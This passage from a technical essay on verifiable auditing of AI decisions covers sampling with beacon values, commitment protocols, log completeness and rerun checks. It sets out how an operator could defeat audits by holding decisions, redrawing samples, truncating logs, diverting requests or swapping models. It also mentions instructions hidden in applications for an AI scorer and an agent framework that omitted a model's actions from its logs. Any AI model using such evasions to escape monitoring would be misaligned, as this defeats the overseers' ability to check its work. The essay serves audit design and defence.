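2. It applies a second hash function to every packet. About 1 percent of packets pass this test and become markers.
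3. When a marker arrives, the router goes through the stored records from the same path. It hashes each record together with the marker and keeps the record if the result falls below a threshold.
4. It deletes the other records from that path. It always keeps the marker's own record, so a provider that drops markers to disrupt the measurement has to report the loss or blame a neighbour that knows better.

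By the time a marker arrives, the provider has normally forwarded the earlier packets and cannot treat them differently. The probability that a packet enters the sample is

(1 − (1 − αm)^β) × s

where α is the path's share of the router's traffic, m is the share of packets that are markers, and s is the selection rate in step 3. The part in the outer brackets is the probability that a marker arrives before newer records overwrite the packet's own. With α = 0.001, m = 0.01 and room for a million records, it is 0.99995, so almost every packet has the same chance s. At ten bytes a record, the buffer takes 10 megabytes of fast memory for each of the router's line cards, plus 1 megabyte of a special searchable kind for the markers.

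### Holding packets to learn their fate

A provider could still cheat by holding packets until the next marker arrives. Argyraki and colleagues pointed out that this would need specially built routers, and suggested settings that would make it backfire. *Retroactive Packet Sampling for Traffic Receipts* (Nikolopoulos, Pappas and colleagues, 2019) showed that the original design was more vulnerable than it looked, because the provider only needs to find out for some packets whether they are sampled.

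Suppose the provider has a fast route that takes 10 milliseconds and a slow one that takes 50, and the fast route has room for half the traffic. An honest provider that splits the packets at random has an average delay of 30 milliseconds. Suppose also that a marker arrives every 25 milliseconds on average. If the provider holds each packet for up to 10 milliseconds, it learns whether the packet is sampled in about a third of cases. Nearly all of these packets are not sampled, so it sends those down the slow route. The fast route then has room for the few packets it knows are sampled and about three-quarters of the packets it is still unsure about. Sampled packets now take about 25 milliseconds on average, including the wait, while the average for all traffic rises to about 38.

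Nikolopoulos and colleagues tested the attack on recorded internet traffic with the same two route times, varying how long the provider held packets and how much traffic the fast route could take. The most successful combination made the provider's delay look 41 percent better than honest behaviour would have.

The repair has two parts. The first is a quiet period of about 100 milliseconds before each marker. A packet that arrives during the quiet period never enters the sample. The provider therefore has to hold a packet for at least 100 milliseconds to learn that it is in the sample, but the fast route saves only 40 milliseconds.

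The quiet period also gives something away. If a marker arrives within 100 milliseconds of a packet, the provider knows that the packet has escaped and can send it down the slow route. If this happened to most packets, the provider could keep the fast route for the others, which include the whole sample. Nikolopoulos and colleagues therefore require

(1 − δ)^(rκ) ≥ 1/e

where δ is the share of packets that are markers, r is the number of packets a second and κ is the length of the quiet period. The left side is the probability that no marker arrives within κ seconds of a packet. It must be at least 37 percent, which allows about one marker per 100 milliseconds on average.

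The second part, adaptive disclosure, keeps each stream of traffic within this limit by making markers rarer when packets arrive faster. In one configuration, about one packet in 46,000 is a marker when a stream carries up to 437,000 packets a second, and about one in 730,000 when it carries more.

With both changes, holding packets always made the provider's delay look worse in the experiments, by as much as 1,122 percent. The provider can still make its packet loss look better, but every millisecond it holds packets adds almost a millisecond to its reported delay. The proof covers only large, steady streams, so it does not apply to a single customer's connection.

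The repaired version also needs less memory. Nikolopoulos and colleagues calculate that it needs a buffer of a few megabytes on a link carrying 10 gigabits a second, roughly a tenth of what the original design needs for the same accuracy. The original uses one marker rate for all traffic, so records from slow streams stay in the buffer until a rare marker arrives. The link already needs about 125 megabytes to queue packets, so the repaired version's buffer adds a few percent.

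### The safe order of events

For the lender, a beacon value takes the place of the marker. Suppose the beacon issues a value every three seconds and the AI system takes ten seconds to decide an application. If the rule uses the first value after the application arrives, that value is public within three seconds. The lender then has at least seven seconds to switch a selected application to a better model.

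Naming a later value at arrival, such as the one due 15 seconds after the application comes in, does not solve the problem. The lender can hold its answer for another five seconds and read the value first. Quiet periods deter an internet provider because the audit measures delay. An applicant who expects to wait a day for a decision will not notice five extra seconds, or even the hour it takes to find a human underwriter. The selection value must therefore wait for the answer, however long that takes:

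1. The lender delivers its answer to the applicant.
2. It commits to the full record of the decision.
3. The deadline for commitments passes.
4. The beacon publishes the selection value.

If the value came before the answer, the lender could improve the selected decisions. If it came between the answer and the commitment, the lender could not change what the applicant had received, but it could still improve the record, for instance by adding a better justification for a refusal. The deadline prevents the lender from waiting for the value and then claiming that it had committed on time.

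The first two steps can happen together, with the commitment attached to the answer. The commitment can also come first, as long as the applicant can check that it matches the answer she receives.

The gap between the deadline and the release of the value has to be larger than any difference between the parties' clocks. *Path-Quality Monitoring in the Presence of Adversaries* (Goldberg, Xiao and colleagues, 2009) addresses this in a system for detecting packet loss. The receiver uses a secret value to decide which packets to acknowledge, then releases it after each interval so that the sender can work out which acknowledgements are missing. If the sender's clock may run up to τ seconds slow, the receiver waits τ seconds after the interval before releasing the value. Otherwise, someone who controlled the route could use the value to tell which packets still in transit would be acknowledged.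 NoCherry leaves about a second between its cutoff and the beacon value, but Karamuk and colleagues tested it on a local network and didn't measure long-distance delays or clock drift, so a live audit may need a wider gap.

The lender could close its list at midnight and use the beacon value due at 00:01. An application that arrives at 23:59:55 and receives its answer at 00:00:05 goes on the next day's list. The lender gains nothing by holding an application past midnight, because its selection then depends on a beacon value that nobody will know for another day.

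The Open Inference Market, by contrast, fixes the beacon round before a worker starts the job, so if the job overruns, the beacon value may appear before the worker answers. The worker gains nothing by waiting for the value, because Lin and Zhang treat a job without a logged receipt as aborted or disputed.

A conversation or long task must end before the value appears. Suppose the rule selects a message on Monday, the auditor will read the entire conversation, and the user returns on Tuesday. An operator that has seen Monday's value knows the conversation will be audited and can give the user better answers from then on.

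The same caution applies when an auditor investigates a complaint. Nikolopoulos and colleagues point out that a provider could treat a customer's traffic better once told to report on that customer. An auditor who suspects that the lender is biased against one district should therefore sample decisions the lender has already committed to, before asking for new ones.

Publishing a higher audit rate for large loans does not create this problem. The lender may well take more care with all large loans, but the selected ones still represent the rest.

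### Hiding the audit among ordinary requests

An auditor can also hide which requests are selected by posing as a customer. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system for checking AI services in which the auditor sends questions that look like anyone else's. The service cannot tell which answers the auditor will challenge, so it has to attach to every answer a commitment to the scores from which the model chose each word. The auditor waits until it has received an answer before revealing who is asking and demanding proof that the promised model produced that answer.

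Auditing a model with test questions works only while those questions look ordinary. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns that a dishonest provider could recognise specially written test questions and send them to the model it claims to be running. In *VeriLLM* (2025), a design for running models across many independent computers, the computers cannot distinguish a check from a customer's request, and the system draws its audit sample only after they have posted their commitments.

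In the method of Godinot and colleagues, the provider knows it is being tested but not which answers the auditor will read. The provider answers a large set of test cases and sends the auditor a digest that fixes the answers. The auditor then fetches a small subset using private information retrieval, a technique for reading entries in a database without its owner learning which ones. The auditor already knows the correct answers to a few of these cases, for example from earlier queries to the provider's public service.

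Suppose the permitted gap between two groups' approval rates is 0.1, the provider's true gap is 0.11, and the auditor knows the correct answers to 20 of the 400 audited cases. A provider that can see which 400 cases are audited needs to change only two answers to pass, and the auditor has a 9.5 percent chance of catching one of them. If the 400 are instead drawn at random from a larger set and hidden from the provider, their gap varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about 0.05 when approval rates are near one half. To pass more than nine times in ten, the provider has to cut the gap in the larger set to about 0.02 by changing 4.5 percent of its answers, which raises the auditor's chance of catching it to about 60 percent.

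Both methods test how a system answers the auditor's own questions. They can't show how well it handled last month's real applications, so the auditor also needs a sample of past decisions.

### The cost of waiting

Until the value appears, the operator has to keep the evidence for every request, because any might be selected. For a loan decision, this may be just the form, the answer and the versions of the model and its instructions. Checking which model wrote a text takes more evidence. Guo and colleagues estimate that even the largest open models need about 1 kilobyte per token (a word or piece of a word). If the lender produces a million explanations a month, averaging 1,000 tokens each, it needs a terabyte of storage with a monthly draw, or about 33 gigabytes with a daily one. A chatbot service that gives a billion answers of that length a day needs 1,000 terabytes with a daily draw,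 or about 42 with an hourly one.

In Guo and colleagues' tests, recording the evidence slowed four models by 0.3 to 1 percent. Producing a proof took 400 to 900 times as long as producing the answer, but the service has to produce one only for answers the auditor challenges.

Frequent draws also protect privacy, because the operator can delete most of the evidence sooner, though it should first allow time for anyone to dispute the draw. The Open Inference Market keeps customers' inputs under restricted access while a challenge is possible and deletes them afterwards.

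### When to audit before release

An audit that follows the safe order begins after the applicant has received the answer. It may lead to a correction or compensation, but it cannot prevent a wrongful refusal that causes someone to lose a house. At an audit rate of 0.001, auditing before the answer is released would stop only about 20 of the lender's 20,000 flawed decisions.

Checks before release are useful when a mistake is hard to undo and the operator can check every case of that kind. If the lender receives 200 applications a month for loans above $1 million, a reviewer can read them all in about 33 hours. An operator could also require approval whenever an AI agent is about to delete customer records or make a large payment. The results of these checks provide no information about the cases that nobody reviewed, so the operator should report these results separately.

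A random audit before release can still measure the system fairly if the operator commits to each decision before learning whether it is selected. The lender's system drafts a decision, commits to it and waits for the beacon. The lender then releases the unselected decisions and sends the selected ones to a reviewer, who can correct them before release. The auditor must estimate the error rate from the original drafts. Every applicant must also check that her decision matches the commitment, because the lender knows which decisions were not selected and could change them before releasing them.

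This makes everyone wait for the beacon, including the 999 in 1,000 applicants whose decisions the rule does not select. A delay of a few seconds matters little for a loan, but a chatbot could no longer display its answer word by word as the model writes it.

Lin and Zhang delay the payment instead. The customer receives the output immediately, but the worker's pay is put on hold, and the auditor has to reach a verdict before the hold ends. In their example the hold lasts seven days. A lender could similarly approve a loan at once and pay out the money after the draw. It cannot put a refusal on hold in this way, so a rejected applicant needs a quick route to a second decision.

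## Proving that no request is missing and no draw was repeated

Holding back the selection value until the lender has committed to its decisions protects only the decisions on the committed list. If the lender leaves its 20,000 flawed decisions off that list, the beacon value selects a fair sample from an incomplete list. An audit must therefore guarantee both that the sample is drawn fairly from the committed list and that the list contains every request. Cryptography can provide most of the first guarantee, but the second also requires evidence from people or systems that the lender does not control.

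Karamuk and colleagues state that the guarantee of NoCherry, a fairness protocol, covers only the committed set. They leave it to the surrounding audit to show that nothing is missing from that set. Similarly, election auditors check the list of stored ballots separately from the draw.

### How NoCherry fixes the list and the draw

Karamuk and colleagues had private AI benchmarks in mind, whose owners want to show that their test questions are sound without publishing them all. Applied to the lender, the protocol has five steps:

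1. The lender hashes each file to get fᵢ. It then hashes this value again with a fixed label and a fresh 256-bit salt sᵢ, which gives the entry cᵢ = SHA-256(label ‖ sᵢ ‖ fᵢ).
2. It lists all the entries, adds the number of files, the audit rate, the selection method, a name for the audit and the current beacon round a, and signs the result.
3. It sends the signed list to several independent servers at once. Each server checks the signature, records the arrival time and decides whether the list came early enough.
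4. When the beacon issues the value for round a + 2, each server computes the sample and signs a receipt containing the list, the arrival time, the beacon value and the selected entries.
5. The lender reveals the selected files and their salts. It may reveal others too, but must label them as voluntary so that nobody mistakes them for part of the sample.

In step 3, a server accepts a list that arrives at time t only if

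T(a) ≤ t + 1 and T(a + 2) > t + 1

where T is the scheduled time of a round in seconds. The first condition stops the lender from naming a round in the distant future, and the second enforces the one-second gap before the deciding value.

Anyone who holds the receipts and the revealed files can check the audit offline, even after the servers have shut down. The verifier checks the lender's and server's signatures, the beacon value and the timing, then recomputes the sample and compares each revealed file with its entry. Until the files are revealed, the servers need only the salted hashes, which disclose nothing about the applicants.

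A server that colluded with the lender could register a list after the draw and sign an earlier arrival time, and checking the receipt would not reveal this. The auditor therefore names several required servers in advance and demands a receipt for the same list from each. One honest server is then enough to block a backdated list. Karamuk and colleagues propose that the lender also sign the beacon value of round a along with the round number. This would prove, without trusting any server, that the lender signed after round a, and an outside timestamping service could prove that the list existed before round a + 2.

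### What the tests showed

Karamuk and colleagues ran 420 trials without a fixed round, in which each of three servers used the next beacon value after the list arrived. The servers used different rounds in 211 trials and drew different samples in 208 of those. With a fixed round, they never disagreed.

The servers accepted only 807 of the 1,890 submissions with a fixed round, mostly because the researchers had deliberately delayed two-thirds of them by one to six seconds. Public relays also often lagged behind the beacon's schedule. Among submissions sent without delay, the servers accepted 70 percent from senders who relied on a relay's "latest" round and 97 percent from senders who also consulted their own clocks.

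A stricter audit would require all three servers to accept the list, which they did in 39 of 70 trials with the relay's round and in 126 of 140 with the clock. The clock trials failed only when the researchers spread the three arrivals over at least 2.5 seconds. A sender has two to five seconds to reach every server, so a lender with slow connections would need a later selection round.

The computation takes little time. On a laptop, committing to 100,000 items took 200 milliseconds, and checking a receipt took 119 milliseconds for a shuffle or 239 for independent tests. Each item adds 67 bytes to the list, so the lender's million applications would need about 67 megabytes. Karamuk and colleagues identify the size of this list as the main obstacle to larger audits.

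### Repeated and abandoned draws

Even when the round is fixed, the lender can prepare several lists of the same files by changing the salts, reordering the entries or adding a dummy file. Each list gets its own sample from the same beacon value. The lender can register five lists and show the auditor only the one whose sample is most favorable to the lender.

In the example of 1,000 items with ten bad ones, a sample of 100 contains a bad item with probability 0.653. The lender escapes unless all five samples do, so its chance of escape is

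1 − 0.653⁵ = 0.88

compared with 0.35 for a single draw. When 50 of the 1,000 items are bad, five attempts raise the chance of escape from 0.0045 to 0.022. Redrawing therefore helps most when the flaws are rare.

NoCherry prevents redrawing by allowing only one list per name. A name consists of the lender's public key, a title such as "loan decisions" and a serial number, for example 3 for March. Each server refuses a second list under a name it has already registered. The auditor fixes the name and the required servers beforehand and accepts only a list with signed receipts from all of them. As long as one of those servers is honest, at most one list can collect every receipt. If the lender sends different versions to different honest servers, none qualifies.

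The lender could still abandon a draw. The beacon value is public, so the lender can compute its sample before it sends any receipts to the auditor. If it dislikes the sample, it can discard the receipts, claim that a server failed to respond and ask to start again under a new name. The excuse would be plausible because honest submissions sometimes fail to reach every server in time.

The auditor therefore asks every required server which list it holds under the name. If any server produces a list that the lender signed, the audit uses that list, and the lender fails unless it can supply all the receipts and files. The lender gets a new name only if every server answers and none has a list registered under the old name. A server cannot make the lender fail by inventing a list, because the auditor ignores any list without the lender's signature. However, an honest lender fails if its list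 reaches only two of three servers, so it has a reason to ask for a later selection round before the audit starts.

A lender can still get around the rule by creating more signing keys, which takes only a moment. With five keys, it can register five lists and present the best one to an auditor who accepts any key. Karamuk and colleagues say the rule does not solve this problem, and they plan to use NoCherry where each institution has a single invited account. A regulator could similarly tie one key to each lending licence, and the licence holder would then have to account for every list registered under that key.

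### Why an intact log can be incomplete

None of this helps if requests never enter the list. Operators often build their lists from a running log, and many logs for AI systems link their entries in a hash chain. The chain value after entry eᵢ is

vᵢ = SHA-256(vᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

If someone alters entry 500, every later value stops matching. But cutting entries off the end leaves the other links intact, so a chain of 1,000,000 applications that loses its last 20,000 is still a valid chain of 980,000. The lender can also remove flawed decisions from the middle and recompute the later values, which takes about a second for a million entries. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a design for controlling robots, points out that hash chaining alone does not stop an attacker from replacing the whole log.

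The checking software may even accept a log with no entries. *PerceptFence* (Negi and Beshane, 2026) describes a privacy filter for AI assistants that watch a user's screen. Negi and Beshane report that their chain check accepts both an empty list and one cut off at the end, and they do not present the check as proof of completeness.

*No Decision Without a Record* (Shaw, 2026) shows by experiment that this can happen by accident. The system tested decides whether AI agents may take actions such as sending an email or issuing a refund. In one configuration, the database confirmed each entry before saving it to disk. Crashes in five test runs erased seven decisions that clients had already received, and every chain still passed verification. Shaw found the losses only because the client software had kept its own record of each decision.

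When the system saved each entry before answering, Shaw found no missing decisions in 70 runs with 155,946 requests, despite crashes, network failures and full disks. One customer's chain could handle a median of 58.5 decisions a second on a laptop. The lender needs fewer than one a second on average, but a chatbot service with a billion answers a day would have to divide them among about 200 such chains. The experiment tested software designed to record every decision, but an operator can leave one out by changing the software so that it never writes the entry.

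### Anchors, public logs and counters

An anchor is a copy of the latest chain value that the operator publishes or deposits with an outside party. *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows* (Kao, 2026) proves that finding two different lists with the same final chain value would require breaking the hash function. An anchor therefore commits the operator to every earlier entry, and anyone who holds it can detect a shortened log.

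The longer the interval between anchors, the more decisions the lender can remove. With hourly anchors, it has up to an hour to read its decisions on about 1,400 applications and drop the bad ones. *Mandato* (Racioppi, 2026), a design for enforcing limits on AI agents, acknowledges this weakness and suggests shorter intervals or a second party that co-signs entries. Once a decision is anchored, the lender can't delete it when a customer complains or the beacon value selects it.

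No anchor can reveal an entry that the operator never wrote. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves this by comparing two possible histories. In one, the operator followed its policy in every case and recorded everything. In the other, it did the same things but also broke the policy once without recording it. The signed entries and anchors are identical in both, so no sound test of them can confirm that the operator always complied. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a logging system that anchors its records on a blockchain, explicitly lists completeness as a non-goal.

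A public append-only log lets people outside the company look for missing entries. Such logs usually arrange their entries in a Merkle tree. The operator hashes each entry, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until a single value, called the root, remains. To prove that application 417,203 is in a log of a million, the operator sends the applicant one neighbouring hash from each level of the tree. The applicant can combine these 20 hashes (640 bytes) with her own entry to recompute the root. A similar short proof shows that today's log contains all of yesterday's entries.

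The best-known example is Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. A log's operator can sign a promise to include a certificate within a fixed delay. If the certificate does not appear in time, the signed promise is evidence against the operator. An AI audit could work the same way, provided the delay ends before the beacon issues the selection value.

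The operator could show applicants a log that includes their applications and show the auditor a shorter one, and both versions would pass every check. *Verifiable AI Refusal Events using SCITT* (Kamimura, 2026), a draft standard for recording the requests that AI systems refuse, recommends that verifiers exchange the signed roots they have received, or that operators register entries with several logs. Two different signed roots for the same log size prove that the log's operator showed two versions.

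Counters expose another kind of deletion, one that leaves a gap in the record numbers. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) describes a prototype, RuntimeGuard-AI V2, that numbers its records from zero and rejects any log with a missing number. A lender that deletes application 417,203 must therefore renumber the later ones or put something in its place. Renumbering contradicts the receipt of every later applicant. If the lender instead fills the gap with a harmless invented application, only the applicant whose number it took can see the substitution.

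A lender that invents applications also risks being caught. If it replaces all 20,000 flawed decisions with invented ones, 2 percent of its list will be invented. An auditor who contacts 100 of the 1,000 applicants in the sample then has an 87 percent chance of contacting at least one person who never applied.

Kamimura adds a counting rule for outcomes. The system logs each attempt before it evaluates the request, and each attempt must later have exactly one outcome:

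attempts = refusals + completed answers + errors

An attempt without an outcome shows that the operator has not recorded what it did with the request. The rule also makes the operator account for failures, which can be common. In Shaw's tests, 287 requests received no answer although the log contained a decision, and 4,548 decisions arrived too late for the client to use. An audit has to specify beforehand whether such cases belong to the population, because otherwise the operator could file bad decisions as technical errors. The rule does not detect the deletion of an attempt together with its outcome, so Kamimura's draft also requires a commitment to the full set of entries. Kamimura knows of no outside implementation so far.

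### How users can expose dropped requests

If the operator signs a receipt when each request arrives, the user has a signed record of her request's number and hash. If the log omits that number or lists it with a different hash, the signed receipt contradicts the log. Because the operator issues the receipt before it knows the decision, it cannot withhold receipts from users whose decisions turn out badly.

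Kim, Bator and colleagues (2026), in *LPOR*, calculate how many users have to check for a similar problem. Cryptocurrency exchanges publish lists of what they owe their customers, and an exchange that is short of money may leave some customers out. If each omitted customer checks the list with probability c, and the exchange omits k customers, the probability that at least one notices is

1 − (1 − c)ᵏ

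If 100 customers are omitted, the chance that at least one of them checks is 9.5 percent when one customer in 1,000 checks, 63 percent when one in 100 does, and 99.4 percent when one in 20 does. Kim and colleagues assume that simpler checks would raise participation from at most 0.1 percent to between 0.5 and 5 percent, but they did not measure this with real customers.

In an AI audit, the order of events matters more than the participation rate. If the lender can compute the selection before its list closes, as it can when it holds the key itself, it can get a sample without flaws by dropping only the 20 or so flawed decisions that the rule selects. An auditor couldn't detect this from the sample size, since 980 files instead of 1,000 is within the normal range. If the lender has to close its list before the beacon issues the value, it doesn't know which 20 to drop, so it has to drop all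 20,000 flawed decisions to be sure that none are in the sample.

| Share of applicants who check | Chance of exposure if the lender drops 20 | Chance of exposure if the lender drops 20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 86.5% |
| 0.1% | 2.0% | over 99.99% |
| 1% | 18.2% | over 99.99% |
| 10% | 87.8% | over 99.99% |

With a late beacon value, the lender is therefore almost certain to be exposed if one applicant in 1,000 checks. Without it, about one in seven would have to check for a 95 percent chance of exposure.

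The formula assumes that omitted applicants are as likely to check as anyone else, but the lender will try to omit people who don't check. If applicants request their proofs from the lender's server, the lender learns who checks and can leave out the others next month. Applicants can avoid this by downloading the whole list of hashes or by giving their receipts to a consumer organisation that checks them in bulk. An app could also keep the receipts and check them automatically. Once the selection value is public, the app could apply an independent selection test to each receipt and confirm that every selected application appears on the audit list.

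Some applicants will not complain even if they notice that their request is missing. Someone who was wrongly approved for a loan has no reason to draw attention to it, and someone who lied on the form has a reason to stay quiet. Receipts therefore reveal missing refusals better than missing approvals.

A single missing entry may also be an accident, like the seven decisions lost in Shaw's crashes. The audit rules could count each proven omission as a flawed decision and set a limit above which the whole audit fails. The lender would then gain nothing by blaming an omission on a crash. Waiting for the disk before issuing each receipt reduces such accidents but slows the system. In Beshane's prototype, it raised the median delay from 0.14 to 16 milliseconds and cut capacity from about 27,000 requests a second to 242. Beshane's receipts also record whether the system waited, so users know how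 well they are protected against a crash.

### Requests answered outside the logged system

These checks don't cover traffic that never reaches the logged system. The lender could process applications from brokers on a second copy of its AI system, without issuing receipts or assigning numbers. The log would still have no gaps, and its counters and anchors would agree. An applicant who knows she should have a receipt can complain, but she has nothing signed by the lender.

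*Notarized Agents* (2026), which proposes that online services sign receipts for what an AI agent does, has the same limitation. An owner who finds no receipts cannot tell whether the agent did nothing or used services that don't issue them. Racioppi's design tries to prevent unrecorded actions by sending everything an agent does through one checkpoint and having the services behind it refuse any other connection. This can keep an agent from bypassing the checkpoint, but an operator that controls both the checkpoint and the services can open another route to them.

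An auditor can look for unlogged traffic by sending test applications through every channel the public uses and checking that each application gets a receipt and appears in the log. If the lender diverts 2 percent of a channel's applications at random, 150 tests through that channel have a 95 percent chance of including at least one that is diverted. The tests are less useful if the lender can recognise them, or if it diverts a kind of application that the auditor did not think to imitate.

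Comparing the log with records that someone else keeps is more direct. Zhao gives the example of a firm whose AI agent sends emails. The agent's signed log passes verification and contains three emails with attachments, while the mail server's records show four from the same account. The mismatch alone does not prove that the log is incomplete, because a person may have sent the fourth email from that account. For the lender, a credit bureau could provide the outside records. If the lender requests a credit report for every applicant, the bureau has an independent count that includes the people who were refused.

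In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this approach on software that runs AI agents. They first made one program omit or invent parts of its own record in 28 runs, and its hash chain passed verification every time. They then kept a second record, outside the software, of the messages between it and the AI model. Comparing the two records in both directions exposed 64 of 66 alterations, with no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. The comparison also showed that SWE-agent, a widely used programming agent, left some of the model's attempted actions out of its records in 19 of 28 runs, a fault that nobody had planted. None of the 16 agent frameworks Dai and colleagues examined keeps a record that an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it.

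A lender that rents its AI model from another company leaves a similar record with that supplier, which has to count the requests to bill for them. The auditor can compare that count with the log, as long as the two companies do not collude. An operator that runs its own model on its own computers has no supplier to keep such a count. Kamimura suggests trusted hardware that can attest which software it is running, but warns that this does not by itself establish that the operator logged every request. The operator could have answered some of them on another machine.

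## Opening and judging the selected decisions

Suppose the beacon value on 1 April selects application 417,203. The applicant asked for a $20,000 loan in March, and the lender's system refused her because her score was 0.5998, just below the 0.6000 needed for approval. The lender now has to open its commitment to this decision. Cryptography helps the auditor a great deal in checking whether the declared system produced the refusal, but the auditor also has to judge whether the refusal was right, and cryptography helps very little with that.

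### The evidence for one decision

To be of any use, the opened file has to contain:

- the application exactly as it arrived, and the version the system read after any conversion or cleaning
- the answer the applicant received, including the score and the explanation
- a hash of the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), the instructions it was given and the cutoff in force
- the settings that affect the result, such as the random seed, the numerical precision and the type of hardware
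- any change an employee made, with the system's original result and the reason, or a statement that nobody intervened

A model's public name does not identify its exact version, because a supplier can change the weights and keep the name. A record of human overrides also matters. If an employee changed an approval to a refusal and the file omits this, a rerun will produce an approval, and the auditor cannot tell whether an employee changed the decision or the model was swapped.

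*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) describes a similar bundle for research proposals scored by a language model. Applicants may hide instructions to the model in white text or document metadata, so the agency cleans each proposal before scoring it. The bundle holds hashes of the original and cleaned text, and a report of anything suspicious. An auditor can then check whether the agency also removed something that would have changed the score. The scoring runs in a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of the processor that signs a statement of which software it loaded. Anyone who relies on that statement must trust the chip's manufacturer.

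### When a file does not arrive

The lender might claim that it lost file 417,203 in a server failure. If the auditor counts each missing file as a flawed decision, the lender gains nothing by hiding the flawed ones. If the auditor left missing files out instead, the lender could withhold the 20 or so flawed files in its sample of 1,000, and the remaining 980 would look perfect. Replacing each missing file with another would hardly help, since only one replacement in 50 would be flawed.

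PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the standard on sampling in US financial audits, is less strict. When the documents for a selected item are missing, the auditor need not examine the item if treating it as misstated would not change the conclusion. Otherwise, the auditor should consider other ways of getting the evidence. The auditor should also consider whether the reason the documents are missing suggests fraud or casts doubt on management's integrity. Under the rule of Australia's standard-setter, the AUASB, an auditor who cannot apply the planned test or a suitable alternative "shall treat that item as a deviation" or a misstatement. The auditor may pick a replacement only if the test does not apply to the selected item.

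The flat rule suits an AI audit better, because the operator may be choosing which files go missing and because the public wants a rate as well as a verdict. Suppose the auditor tolerates 30 flawed files in 1,000 and finds 12. If another 18 are missing, the verdict doesn't change, but the flaw rate could be as high as 3 percent instead of 1.2 percent. Files the lender lost by accident will also count against it, which gives it a reason to keep backups. The applicant may be able to supply her own copy of a missing form, which the auditor can check against the hash in her receipt.

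Refusals are harder to attribute when several parties have to cooperate. *Holding Secrets Accountable* (Lycklama, Viand and colleagues, 2024) describes Arc, a system for auditing models whose training data, weights and customer inputs belong to different parties, who keep them secret from one another. The parties run the audit as a joint computation, which any of them could stop by dropping out. Arc therefore requires a protocol that identifies whoever caused the failure, since otherwise a party could block audits without consequences.

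### Rerunning the declared system

To check that the declared system produced an answer, an auditor can replay the decision by running the committed model on the committed input with the same settings. A simple scoring formula should give exactly the same result, but a large neural network running on graphics processors may not, even if everyone is honest.

Honest reruns can differ because of rounding. A computer that keeps four significant digits calculates (1,000 + 0.4) + 0.4 as 1,000, but 1,000 + (0.4 + 0.4) as 1,001. Graphics processors split long sums into many parts and may combine them in a different order each time. The differences are normally tiny, but application 417,203 missed the cutoff by only 0.0002, so an honest rerun might approve it. Differences in text are more visible because a language model chooses each word based on the previous ones, so a single different word can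 change the rest of the explanation. An auditor who required identical text would therefore accuse honest lenders, but accepting any similar text could let a lender's use of a cheaper model go undetected.

IMMACULATE, the system in which an auditor poses as a customer, avoids this problem by keeping the words of the answer fixed. When the auditor challenges an answer, the service runs a high-precision reference version of the model, which it committed to at the outset, on those same words. The service then proves how far the reference's scores at each step differ from the scores it committed to with the answer. One measure is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. If the service's model gave "declined" a probability of 0.7 and "approved" 0.3, and the reference gives them 0.6 and 0.4, the distance is 0.1.

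Guo and colleagues measured these distances for LLaMA3-70B, a model with 70 billion weights. When the service ran it honestly with 16-bit numbers, the distance exceeded 0.1 at 0.017 percent of steps. This rose to 1.7 percent with 8-bit numbers, which require less computation, and to 11 percent when the service secretly substituted a model with 8 billion weights. The auditor flags an answer if too many of its steps exceed a set distance.

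Across several models and sets of questions, this test flagged 42 to 99 percent of answers from a substituted model, but only 1.3 to 10.3 percent of answers computed with 8-bit numbers. It flagged no honest answers. A few thousand answers are too few to establish a very low false-alarm rate, so Guo and colleagues extrapolated from the most extreme honest answers and estimated the rate to be below 1 in 100,000.

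A weak test can still catch a persistent cheat. If the service cheats on a share α of requests and the test detects each instance with probability d, the number of queries that leaves it a probability η of escaping is

N = ln η / ln(1 − αd)

With α = 0.1, d = 0.01 and η = 0.05, the audit needs about 3,000 queries, however many customers the service has. Detecting a substituted model, with d = 0.42, takes only about 70. Guo and colleagues assume that an operator who cheats does so on at least 10 percent of requests, because the purpose is to save money. If the operator cheated on 1 percent, the audit would need 30,000 queries at d = 0.01, so the method is poorly suited to catching an operator that mistreats a small group of customers.

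The paper's abstract says IMMACULATE works without trusted hardware. The version Guo and colleagues tested avoids special graphics processors, but it produces its proofs inside a sealed area of an ordinary processor, so the auditor still has to trust that chip. Because the service attaches a commitment to every answer, an auditor could also demand the same proof for past answers that a precommitted selection rule picks, such as the explanation sent with application 417,203.

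### Drawing the checkpoints after the record is fixed

In *TensorCommitments*, Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues (2026) sample the computation behind a single answer. A language model passes its input through a stack of layers, each of which produces a large array of numbers. The service commits to all of these arrays with one short value, which it sends with the answer. The verifier draws the layers and positions to check only after this, because a service that knew them earlier could calculate those numbers correctly and fake the rest. The service then opens the numbers at those positions and the numbers they were calculated from, and the verifier repeats the calculation using the model's weights.

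The probability of catching a false calculation is at least

p × (1 − (1 − ρ)ᵏ)

where p is the probability that the verifier draws a given faulty layer, ρ is the share of wrong numbers in it and k is how many of its numbers the verifier checks. With p = 0.5, ρ = 0.01 and k = 300, this is 48 percent. Ten such answers, each with a fresh draw, would all escape with a probability of about 0.2 percent.

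Checking a few points takes much less computation than proving the whole calculation. In a test of TensorCommitments on LLaMA2-13B, generating an answer took about ten seconds. The commitment and proofs added a tenth of a second, and verification took 12 milliseconds without a graphics processor. zkLLM, an earlier system that proves every operation, took 803 seconds to produce its proof and four seconds to verify it. zkLLM detected every attack in the comparison, while TensorCommitments detected 96 percent.

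Baser and colleagues also tried concentrating the checks on the layers that most affect the output. If the verifier always checks the same layers, a service that knows this policy can tamper with the others undetected. But most of that tampering did no harm, and only 4 percent of attacks both escaped detection and changed the output. When the verifier chose layers at random, 20 percent of attacks escaped detection, and 11 percent both escaped and changed the output. Mixing the two policies gives every layer some chance of being checked while keeping most of the checks on the important ones.

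TensorCommitments' verifier needs the model's weights, which a lender may be willing to give an auditor but not the public. IMMACULATE keeps the weights secret. TensorCommitments also requires someone to generate secret numbers and then destroy them, because anyone who kept them could forge openings. Several parties can generate the numbers jointly to reduce this risk.

### Why a certified model can still fail

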